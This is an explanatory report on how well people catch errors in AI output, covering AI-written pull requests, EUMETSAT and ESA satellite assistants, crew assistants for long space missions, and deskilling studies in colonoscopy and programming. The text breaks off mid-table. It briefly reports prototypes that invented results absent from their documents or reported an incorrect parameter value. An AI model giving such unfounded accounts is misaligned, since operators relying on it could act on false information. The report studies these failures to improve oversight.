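In a typical workflow, a developer describes a change to an AI tool such as Claude Code, which writes most or all of the code. The developer opens a pull request, an automated AI reviewer comments on it, and a colleague may read it, approve it or both. Once the change is merged, it becomes part of the product. A silent error might be a change that groups customers' messages by day using the server's time zone instead of the customer's, so that messages sent near midnight appear under the wrong day. The product wouldn't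 crash, and a test that used only midday messages would pass.

The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They calculated the main trend from 564 developers active for at least three months. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase is due to AI, whose effect He and colleagues put at 1.46 times in their main estimate, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. They also found little sign that developers had gamed the target by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

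In total, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

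The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and to have handled the extra reviews by approving them without comment. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

Leniency towards AI-written code doesn't seem to explain this. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. But about 90% of pull requests carried the label by the end, so nearly all of them were getting less human attention.

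*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for much of it.

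Less human review also doesn't necessarily lower the catch rate. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The AI reviewers at He and colleagues' company may have caught a larger or smaller share of defects than the tired human reviewers they replaced. We can't tell from the records, because nobody knows how many defects there were to find.

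### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues looked for signs of damage in two other figures. One was the share of pull requests that the company merged, which stayed roughly flat, drifting down from 91% to 85%. As they point out, this is weak evidence about quality, because the reviewers who decide what to merge had become less demanding or been replaced.

The revert rate is more informative. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If careless reviewing had let through many changes that broke the product, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious failures.

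It is much weaker evidence about silent errors, because someone has to notice a defect before anyone can revert it. Even then, the team may prefer to repair the faulty change. The number of reverts therefore depends on four things:

reverts = changes × share with a defect × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects reverted.

Suppose that 4% of 1,000 changes contain a defect, developers notice half of these defects, and they revert half of the ones they notice. That gives 10 reverts and leaves 20 defects unnoticed. Now suppose that the share with a defect doubles to 8%, but the defects are subtler and developers notice only a quarter of them. If they still revert half of the ones they notice, there are still 10 reverts, but 60 unnoticed defects. If the company also makes twice as many changes, it has 120 unnoticed defects instead of 20, and the revert rate is still 1%. These numbers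 are made up, and nothing in the study shows that this happened, but a flat revert rate can't rule it out.

The way researchers count reverts can also make the revert rate understate errors. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts a change as reverted if a later pull request within 30 days has "revert" in its title and refers to the original. The rate therefore leaves out the time zone mistake if a developer finds it after six weeks or corrects it in a pull request called "fix message dates". Rapid growth in output also lowers the rate, because reverts of changes from an earlier, smaller batch are compared with today's larger batch.

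By April 2026, AI use had raised the number of bug fixes per developer to an estimated 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that the AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature. He and colleagues call this finding only suggestive, because they couldn't see whether the fixes touched the same files.

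They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they couldn't rule out problems that take longer to appear. They note that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company is also close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

### Assistants for satellite controllers

Satellite controllers work with a great deal of written material, much of it old. At SpaceOps 2025, a space operations conference in Montreal, two European groups presented AI assistants that help people find information in this material.

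*Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes four prototypes at EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites. Its programmes run for 20 years or more, and engineers who understand the workarounds in the control software leave before a programme ends. The first prototype, Mofie, answers questions about that software. When someone types a question into the team's issue tracker, Mofie finds the ten most relevant passages in each of several collections, such as requirements, manuals and past anomaly reports, and a language model writes an answer from them.

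The user sees the question and the answer, but errors could also enter earlier, when the collections were built. The team removed tables and images from the documents and had a language model summarise the rest. Mofie therefore can't find a limit that appeared only in a table, and if the summarising model garbled a sentence, the model that answers questions will work from the garbled version.

Vicente and colleagues showed four of Mofie's answers, two of which were good. In the third, Mofie gave a procedure that used the wrong part of the system, but the user still found the needed information and considered the answer helpful. In the fourth, Mofie invented results that weren't in its documents. The third case shows why satisfaction ratings can be a poor measure of quality. This user knew enough to work around the error, but someone newer might have followed the procedure as written.

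The second prototype, Fiona, can operate control systems and satellite simulators. A language model turns a request into a command name, ordinary software runs the command, and the same model, given different instructions, puts the result into plain language. When a user asked for the value of one parameter, Fiona failed to retrieve it and reported an incorrect result. It got a parameter right in another example, and the team blamed the failure on the length of the preceding conversation. A controller could catch such an error by looking up the parameter in the control system, but she would be using Fiona to avoid that step.

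Alex, the third prototype, carries out written flight procedures step by step. Sara, the fourth, reads software fault reports and tries to reproduce the faults on simulators. Sara's most worrying silent error would be a false "cannot reproduce", which could lead the maintenance team to set aside a real fault. The prototypes ran on fairly small models that EUMETSAT could host itself, and the team wasn't trying to build finished products, so the particular mistakes are weak evidence of what current models would do. Four examples are also too few to estimate an error rate.

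*Bridging ESA Innovations with Commercial Space Operations* (Madhogaria, Nidugala and colleagues, 2025) reports that flight control teams regularly use OCAI, the European Space Agency's assistant, on 14 missions, and that the company Telespazio is connecting it to a commercial control system. When a controller types a query, OCAI searches telemetry archives, procedures, anomaly reports, manuals and logs. It looks for exact words and for passages with a similar meaning, then ranks the results.

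OCAI is a search engine, and its omissions can be hard to notice. If an anomaly report from eight years ago uses a different name for the same valve and doesn't appear in the results, the controller may conclude that the problem is new. But she reads the original documents that OCAI finds, so it can't misquote them. That may change, because the developers are adding language models that write answers and reports from the documents. The answers will come with references, so controllers who follow them can check the answers against the documents. Madhogaria and colleagues stress the need for explanations and quality standards, but report no test of whether controllers notice when OCAI is wrong.

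In a plant control room, operators can sometimes detect the error from how the machinery behaves. If a procedure system like the one in Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear experiment wrongly reported an open relief valve as closed, the pressure would start to fall, and an operator watching a separate gauge could see the contradiction. This protection depends on the gauge having its own sensor, because a faulty sensor shared with the procedure system would give both the same wrong data.

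### Where an error is easiest to find

Science, management and operations differ in how soon an error becomes apparent and how easily someone can test for it. They also differ in whether the person checking could have done the work without AI, which affects whether she would recognise a wrong answer.

| Work | When an error shows itself | Cost of a useful test | Could the checker do it unaided? |
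|---|---|---|---|
| Research code | Often only if someone repeats the analysis | Low, once she thinks of the test | Experienced programmers usually could |
| Literature summary | When someone reads the papers | Low for invented papers, high for omitted ones | Usually, but slowly |
| Loan or hiring file | After months or years, or never for rejected applicants | High, because she has to reread the file | Usually, but this can use up the time saved |
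| Software change | Within minutes if a test covers it, otherwise when a user complains | Low for expected problems | Usually, though perhaps not in unfamiliar code |
| Satellite reading | When someone looks at the original data | Low | Yes |
| Satellite procedure | When a step fails, on a simulator if the team tries it there first | Moderate | Experienced controllers could, newcomers might not |

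These judgements are based on how the work is done, and individual jobs will vary. They suggest that management is the worst placed to learn from mistakes. A loan officer who approves a file the AI got wrong gets no correction that week, so she can come to trust the AI more because she never hears about its errors. Research code can stay wrong just as long, but a scientist can usually test it in an afternoon, so the low rate of testing in science is easier to fix than the lack of feedback in management.

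Operations get the fastest feedback, but it can arrive too late. Developers can undo a bad software change in minutes, but a satellite controller may not be able to reverse a command that has used up fuel. Operators therefore need to catch errors before they cause irreversible damage. Trying a procedure on a simulator first helps because a failure there does little harm.

The last column may change as AI lets people take on unfamiliar work. At the software company, output rose most among managers, many of whom had previously written little code. EUMETSAT built Mofie because the people who knew the old systems were leaving. In both places, AI is especially useful to people who may struggle to tell when it is wrong. A crew of six on a long mission would have the same problem with much of its equipment, since nobody aboard can be an expert on everything.

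## What can AI do for a crew on a long mission, and how has it been tested?

A large team on the ground helps astronauts on the International Space Station notice faults. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that at any moment, more than 80 specialists are monitoring data, looking for anomalies, planning responses and following the crew through its procedures. These specialists can often correct a mistake within seconds. On Apollo 16, for example, mission control spotted loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to get them down before they snagged.

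A crew near Mars couldn't get help that quickly. Several teams are building AI assistants to do some of ground control's work on board, and have tested them in laboratories and mock habitats. Most trials measured how well the assistant worked or how much it helped, and only one was clearly designed to have the assistant make mistakes.

### What the delay takes away

A message to Mars and its reply can take up to 44 minutes, or about 22 minutes each way, according to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor*. The time people on the ground spend working on the problem adds to that delay. In slides presenting their work, Parisi and colleagues allow 20 minutes for each leg and 15 minutes to work on the problem, so the crew receives advice based on readings that are nearly an hour old.

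Parisi and colleagues reviewed incidents from Apollo and the space station to estimate which jobs the crew would have to take over as the communication delay grows.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew has to do without live help |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Pilot the spacecraft |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Carry out complex procedures with nobody able to stop a mistake in time |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Make some urgent decisions |
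| About 10 minutes | Manage the spacecraft and respond to unexpected failures |

The figures above three seconds are estimates, because no crew has flown with a longer delay.

One of the incidents was a cooling failure on the space station in 2013, when a pump in one of the two cooling loops shut down automatically. A flight controller immediately began restarting it, while others worked out which equipment to switch off before it overheated. Half an hour later the loop was still too cold, so the team began testing a valve while engineers searched records that existed only on Earth. Replacing the pump module took 12 days of round-the-clock work and a spacewalk.

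On the way to Mars, a crew of four would have to handle the first hour alone. Two people would restart the pump, one doing the procedure and the other checking each step. The other two would decide what to switch off, and somebody would have to make sense of about 30 alarms. An AI assistant that sorted the alarms and found the right procedure would be a great help. But if it identified the wrong part as faulty, nobody on Earth could correct it for at least 40 minutes.

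Delay matters much less for slow errors. In the invented habitat, carbon dioxide rises by about 4 parts per million in an hour, so a controller on Earth who looked at the plots could catch the missing line in plenty of time, even if the crew were on Mars. Parisi and colleagues expect crews to keep using the ground's expertise for anything slow enough to discuss. But in this example, mission control receives the same summary as the crew. It would need the sensor readings to provide an independent check, and a slow link to Earth makes it tempting to send only the summary.

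### How often something urgent breaks

Parisi and colleagues counted 33 urgent, unexpected incidents of unknown origin on the space station from 2001 to 2019, or about 1.7 a year. *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*, a NASA evidence review by Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021), puts the rate at three to four a year while the station was new. It also reports that on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control in real time to deal with significant anomalies.

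The rate depends on what counts as urgent. Gore and colleagues also cite an analysis of the station's records that found 18 equipment malfunctions needed an urgent response from 2002 to 2019, or one a year. At the higher rate of 1.7 a year, a crew has about a 13% chance of at least one incident in 30 days and should expect about four in 30 months. A new spacecraft could easily have more.

NASA tracks the danger as the risk of inadequate human-systems integration architecture, where "architecture" means the arrangement of people, machines and communications that runs a mission. With less live support, a crew may fail to respond to a critical malfunction or to detect a dangerous mistake in a procedure. NASA accepts this risk in low Earth orbit, where crews can talk to the ground and evacuate quickly. It lists the risk as requiring mitigation for Mars missions and longer lunar missions, and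 Parisi and colleagues report a rating of red, or high, for Mars and the lunar surface.

The rating relies heavily on expert judgement and evidence from other fields, such as aviation. Gore and colleagues acknowledge that spaceflight evidence is lacking and that nobody has systematically measured how performance changes as ground support decreases.

These counts cover equipment failures, not AI errors, but they suggest how rarely a crew would see its assistant handle a real emergency. If the assistant diagnoses nine in ten urgent failures correctly and the crew has four of them in 30 months, there is about a two-in-three chance that it gets all four right. The crew would then come home without having seen it give a wrong diagnosis in an emergency. Most of their trust would be based on routine jobs, which may be a poor guide to how the assistant handles an unfamiliar failure.

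### What Daphne-AT does

A NASA-funded team at Texas A&M University developed Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for handling life-support failures. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

Suppose the carbon dioxide scrubber breaks down. Daphne-AT receives live readings of oxygen, carbon dioxide, trace contaminants and other measurements, and compares each with its normal range. When carbon dioxide rises above its limit, Daphne-AT alerts the crew and searches for possible causes in a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked entries covering the life-support components, the ways they fail and the procedures that fix them. It shows the crew member the possible causes and matching procedures, and she carries out the repair herself.

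Each step can fail differently. A range check misses a trend that stays within the range, such as the habitat's slow climb in carbon dioxide. The knowledge graph comes largely from existing procedures, so it may have no good match for an unforeseen failure. Parisi and colleagues argue that no single procedure will solve the most dangerous incidents, and the cooling failure is an example.

The first version of Daphne-AT also couldn't use anything the crew had seen. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues give the example of readings that fit either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. A crew member could look at the filter and find it clean, but she had no way to tell Daphne-AT. She would have to decide whether to trust her own observation or the diagnosis, and automation bias could lead her to choose wrongly. The team was developing a version that would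 ask her to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis.

### Better in the laboratory, no faster in the habitat

The first experiment was a laboratory test with 12 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of about 25. Each participant tried to fix five simulated life-support failures in a session with Daphne-AT and five in a session without it. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports these averages.

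| Measure | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved, out of 5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Reported workload | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The first two differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for both). Participants also worked faster with the assistant. They got through about 50% more failures while feeling less burdened, which is a large benefit even in a study this small.

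The rise in situation awareness narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In early 2022, Selva and colleagues nevertheless described it as a significant improvement. In a news article about the team's later journal paper, Texas A&M Engineering reports no significant change.

The measure is also a weak test of whether people knew what was going on, because participants rated their own awareness. Someone who believed a wrong diagnosis could feel she understood the situation well. For research, Gore and colleagues recommend objective methods, in which experimenters question people about the situation during the task.

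The second study of Daphne-AT took place in the Human Exploration Research Analog, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live for 45 days as if on a space mission. During the first mission, in late 2021, each crew member worked alone on six failures, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder failures, again using Daphne-AT for half of them.

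Texas A&M Engineering reports that the study covered eight crews, whose members included NASA engineers and pilots, and that Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long they took to resolve failures. The number of crews is uncertain because *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) gives four missions and 16 people. The count of eight may include later missions.

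Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks training and experience explain part of the difference between the habitat and laboratory results. The habitat crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve different failures, and the team had a limited number of failures to give them. This makes sense, because someone who recognises a failure can go straight to the right procedure, so an assistant that finds procedures saves them little time.

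If he is right, Daphne-AT would help a well-trained crew with familiar failures less than the laboratory result suggests. The crew would need more help with unfamiliar failures, but a knowledge graph built from existing procedures is least useful for those. The team could test this by giving experienced crews failures that neither their training nor the procedures cover.

The habitat result may also have come from using Daphne-AT without its natural-language interface, which the team had dropped after speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. Or the study may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. No full paper on the habitat results seems to have appeared, and without the actual times and their spread, readers can't tell whether the study rules out a gain as large as the one in the laboratory.

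None of the published accounts of these two studies mentions a deliberately wrong diagnosis. More than 70% of the laboratory participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy, which may have been a fair judgement of a system that was usually right. Unlike the AutoCAMS experiments, these studies can't show whether people would catch a wrong diagnosis.

### An assistant that was wrong on purpose

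In a later experiment, the team did vary how often Daphne was wrong (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*). They randomly assigned 30 people to a version of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed spacecraft failures in two sessions, one with explanations of Daphne's recommendations and one without.

The assistant's accuracy had a significant effect on how well people performed, how hard they felt they worked and how confident they were in their answers, but no significant effect on how much they trusted the assistant. This would be worrying if it held up, because people should trust a less accurate assistant less. But with about ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Each person also used an assistant at only one level, so they had no better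 or worse one to compare it with.

Overall performance doesn't give the catch rate, because it combines following good advice with rejecting bad advice. Suppose the assistant diagnoses 8 of 10 failures correctly and a participant also gets 8 right. She may have followed it every time, for a catch rate of 0%, or she may have caught both of its errors and wrongly rejected two correct diagnoses, for a catch rate of 100%. Experimenters can measure the catch rate by scoring the failures with wrong advice separately.

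Explanations improved performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence. The increase in trust is good only if people still reject wrong recommendations, and the average scores don't show whether they did.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, then tested cases in which Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words or broad categories in one session, and gave numbers and detailed reasons in the other. People did worse when uncertainty was high, but the more detailed explanations helped, especially then.

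That is useful evidence about how to present uncertainty, but an uncertain diagnosis differs from an error that comes without warning. A crew member who sees two causes with similar likelihoods has a reason to investigate. The habitat's summary gave no such reason because the assistant had not identified any uncertainty to report.

### Medical advice without a doctor

NASA and Google are developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant for crews that can't consult a doctor on Earth in time. The crew's medical officer describes a patient's symptoms, and the assistant helps her diagnose the problem and choose a treatment. According to *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions*, Google trained the system on spaceflight literature, and the partners are now testing and refining it with doctors.

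Google Cloud reports that the first trials covered a wide range of medical scenarios and scored the assistant's output with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, which medical schools use to assess students' clinical skills. Google considers the early results promising. CIO Tech Outlook's *NASA, Google Build AI Medical Assistant for Deep-Space Missions* reports a diagnostic accuracy of 88% for an ankle injury, but this is a secondhand figure from a preliminary test, and the model may well have improved since.

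The reported trials tested the assistant rather than the person using it, so they don't show how often a medical officer would catch its mistakes. To measure that, researchers would have to deliberately show medical officers wrong diagnoses and record what they did. A medical officer may have limited medical training, and even the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong.

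In 2026 Google described a robotic extension of the project. As TechRadar explains, an astronaut with severe back pain, possibly from a kidney stone, could ask for an ultrasound scan. The robot would fetch and help position the equipment, and the medical officer would examine the images and decide what to do. In early laboratory trials, the robot found and moved a medical bag 85% of the time.

If the robot fails to bring the bag, the astronaut can see that and fetch it herself. A wrong diagnosis of the back pain could go unnoticed much longer. The robot might help people catch such an error, because a medical officer is more likely to do a scan if it takes less effort, and the scan could contradict the assistant's diagnosis. This is still speculative, since the robot is a proof of concept and the reported result doesn't cover ultrasound scans or anyone's ability to notice bad advice.

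### A month at a Mars research station

The French space agency CNES has tested its assistant, AMAIA, with people living in simulated isolation. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can answer questions, search manuals, read sensors, control equipment, direct a rover and schedule actions for later. It runs entirely on local computers, so it keeps working when the link to Earth is down.

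When a crew member types or says something, a small program first checks whether the input matches a familiar command, such as turning on the greenhouse light. If the match is clear, AMAIA carries out the command in about 0.2 seconds. Otherwise a language model selects a tool, processes the result, and either calls another tool or answers. This usually takes 5 to 12 seconds.

The crew would notice at once if the greenhouse light stayed off, but a scheduled action is riskier because a mistake has no immediate effect. One of the team's examples is a request to turn off a fan in 20 minutes. If AMAIA chose the wrong room, the crew member might be busy elsewhere by the time the fan there stopped.

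AMAIA can also plot carbon dioxide over the past 24 hours, but that wouldn't have helped the habitat's crew much. The slow climb doesn't stand out from the ordinary swings of a single day, so someone had to think of asking for two weeks of data.

Six people used AMAIA through a text chat during a one-month mission at the Mars Desert Research Station, where the crew could contact mission support only during a short daily window. They praised the interface as clear, responsive and easy to use. The mission also helped the developers find and fix speech recognition problems and some minor bugs.

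Baron and colleagues do not report giving the crew any deliberately wrong answers. They measured how quickly AMAIA responded but had not yet formally measured how often it was right. The crew's praise is good evidence that they found it convenient, but it does little to show that they would notice its errors, because a crew that missed them all might praise it just as warmly.

The developers' plans make that question more pressing. They want AMAIA to write daily and weekly activity logs and draft anomaly reports, much like the assistant in the habitat. They are also building a shared memory, so that if one crew member reports a fault, AMAIA can take it into account when a colleague asks about the system's status. This would save people from repeating themselves, but if AMAIA recorded the report wrongly, it could give everyone the same wrong information. Two crew members' accounts might then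 agree because both came from AMAIA.

A crew also can't assume that its assistant will be as capable as the best models on Earth. AMAIA uses a fairly small language model, compressed to run on local hardware. Gore and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines could support lines of inquiry into a failure but not invent them. Given newer models, that claim is too broad for AI in general, but it may still be closer to the truth for a model small enough to run on a spacecraft.

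### Rover drives that engineers could check first

AI has also planned drives for Perseverance, NASA's rover on Mars. Engineers checked the plans in a simulation before sending them, which was possible because the rover could stay parked until they finished. A crew with a failing air supply may not have time for such a check.

A simulation can show that a route would tilt the rover too far, but it is less likely to reveal a rock missing from the terrain map, especially if the AI planned the route from the same map. These were working drives that didn't test the engineers, so a safe arrival doesn't show how many bad plans they would have caught. Researchers could measure that by mixing in a few routes with known flaws.

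### What crews say they want

Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, surveyed 123 specialists about AI in crewed spacecraft, and 25 responded. Most of the respondents had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions. None favoured fully autonomous decision-making. They preferred an assistant under human supervision, accepted more risk in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation, and considered it essential to be able to override the AI at any time.

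About four-fifths of the population didn't respond, and those who did may have had stronger views than those who didn't. Even if the 25 respondents had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with about one in ten of the whole group favouring full autonomy. The result is still reasonable evidence that few of these people support it.

The survey asked about preferences and did not involve an assistant that could make errors. A person can also want an override without having a reason to use it.

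All 25 respondents also wanted to help develop and train the AI systems they would use. Helping could give them such a reason if it showed them how the assistant fails.

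## Does the ability to catch errors last through months of reliance?

An operator who relies on an assistant for months can get worse at catching its errors because she checks less or because she loses the skill to spot them. She may also never acquire that skill. In the habitat, the engineer who stops opening the carbon dioxide plot is checking less. If she opens it and can no longer tell a failing scrubber from the ordinary swings, she has lost a skill. The geologist may never have had that skill, because the assistant has written the summaries since the day she arrived.

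Each of these changes lowers the catch rate, which is the product of two shares:

catch rate = share of errors she properly checks for × share of those she recognises.

Suppose the engineer starts the mission checking for 90% of errors and recognising 80% of those, so she catches 72%. Her catch rate would fall to 36% if she later checked for only 45% of errors and still recognised 80% of those, or if she kept checking for 90% but recognised only 40% of those. A geologist who checks for 90% but never learned to recognise more than 40% of those would also catch 36%.

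The catch rates are the same, but the remedies differ. Training would do little for an engineer who has stopped looking, since even perfect recognition would raise her catch rate only from 36% to 45%. She needs a reason to look, such as seeing the assistant fail, though the effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly among the programmers in the planted-defect experiment. An engineer who has lost the skill would catch only 40% of errors even if she checked everything, so she needs practice at reading the plots herself. The geologist needs someone to show her what a failing scrubber looks like before practice can help her much.

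To find out whether someone misses faults because she doesn't look or because she can't recognize them, a colleague could give her a set of plots, tell her that one contains a fault, and ask her to find it. If she finds it, she probably misses faults at work because she doesn't look. If she doesn't find it, an old score on a similar test would show whether she ever could. Reading plots is also practice, so someone who stops checking them may eventually forget how.

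### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The date of a patient's appointment then determined whether the AI was on or off, so the doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided colonoscopies with those from the roughly three months before the AI was introduced. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get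 used to the system.

The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%.

The study measured how well doctors find growths on their own, not how often they catch the AI's mistakes. The two are related because when the AI misses a growth, the doctor has to find it herself. But doctors may search differently when the AI is on, so the fall in unaided detection doesn't by itself show that they catch fewer of its mistakes.

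The missed growths may also have been among the less serious ones. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, though advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

### Did they lose a skill?

A comparison of two periods can also reflect other changes between them, such as the workload at these centres. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity to treat patients on their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounder, but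 they had no data on how long each bowel inspection took, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

More of the later patients were also men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, but the later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the number found. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma after the AI arrived. Those two characteristics therefore probably don't explain the drop, but the adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

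The fall also varied between doctors and centres. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a difference that could easily be chance. Centres with higher rates at the start fell further, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the overall rate before the AI had been unusually high.

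The detection rate on AI days was also lower than expected. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had become worse only when the AI was off, their rate on AI days should have been well above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, although the difference from 28.4% was not statistically significant. Something may have lowered detection on all days, possibly the heavier workload or doctors searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

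Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, suggesting that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it. That is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in performance.

Even if it did, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Osmani doubted that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to the AI's support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. If this explanation is right, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less thoroughly. Retraining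 them to recognise adenomas would then be the wrong remedy.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the study's result more favourably in a letter. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may put the effort into something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall to view. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The study can't show whether the doctors redirected their effort in this way. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was hypothesis-generating and called for clinical trials to test whether the effect is real.

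### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting fall

In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

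| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last. The data also rule out a lasting fall in the odds as large as the Polish one, at least for polyps of this size. But the Polish decline may have been mostly in smaller polyps, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

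Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. An effect on habits might disappear once the AI is gone, so both results could be right. If so, a crew on a long mission is more like the Polish doctors, because it would keep using its assistant and would need to catch errors during that time.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. They were still learning, and on average they did their last set of colonoscopies almost a year and a half after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last period, and one did only 14.

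Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years. Their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) says that doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when they worked without AI, and may have learned from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same difficulty here, since doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, fairly calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. The studies don't establish that experienced people lose the skill, but they give hospitals good reason to keep measuring detection without AI.

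### Programmers who never learned to debug

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete answer, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

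Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without (p = 0.01). The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either is a large difference after about half an hour of work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

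The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. They would need this skill to catch an assistant's mistakes. The gap was probably widest there because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall difference.

People used the assistant in very different ways. After watching recordings of their screens, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them into six groups.

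| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
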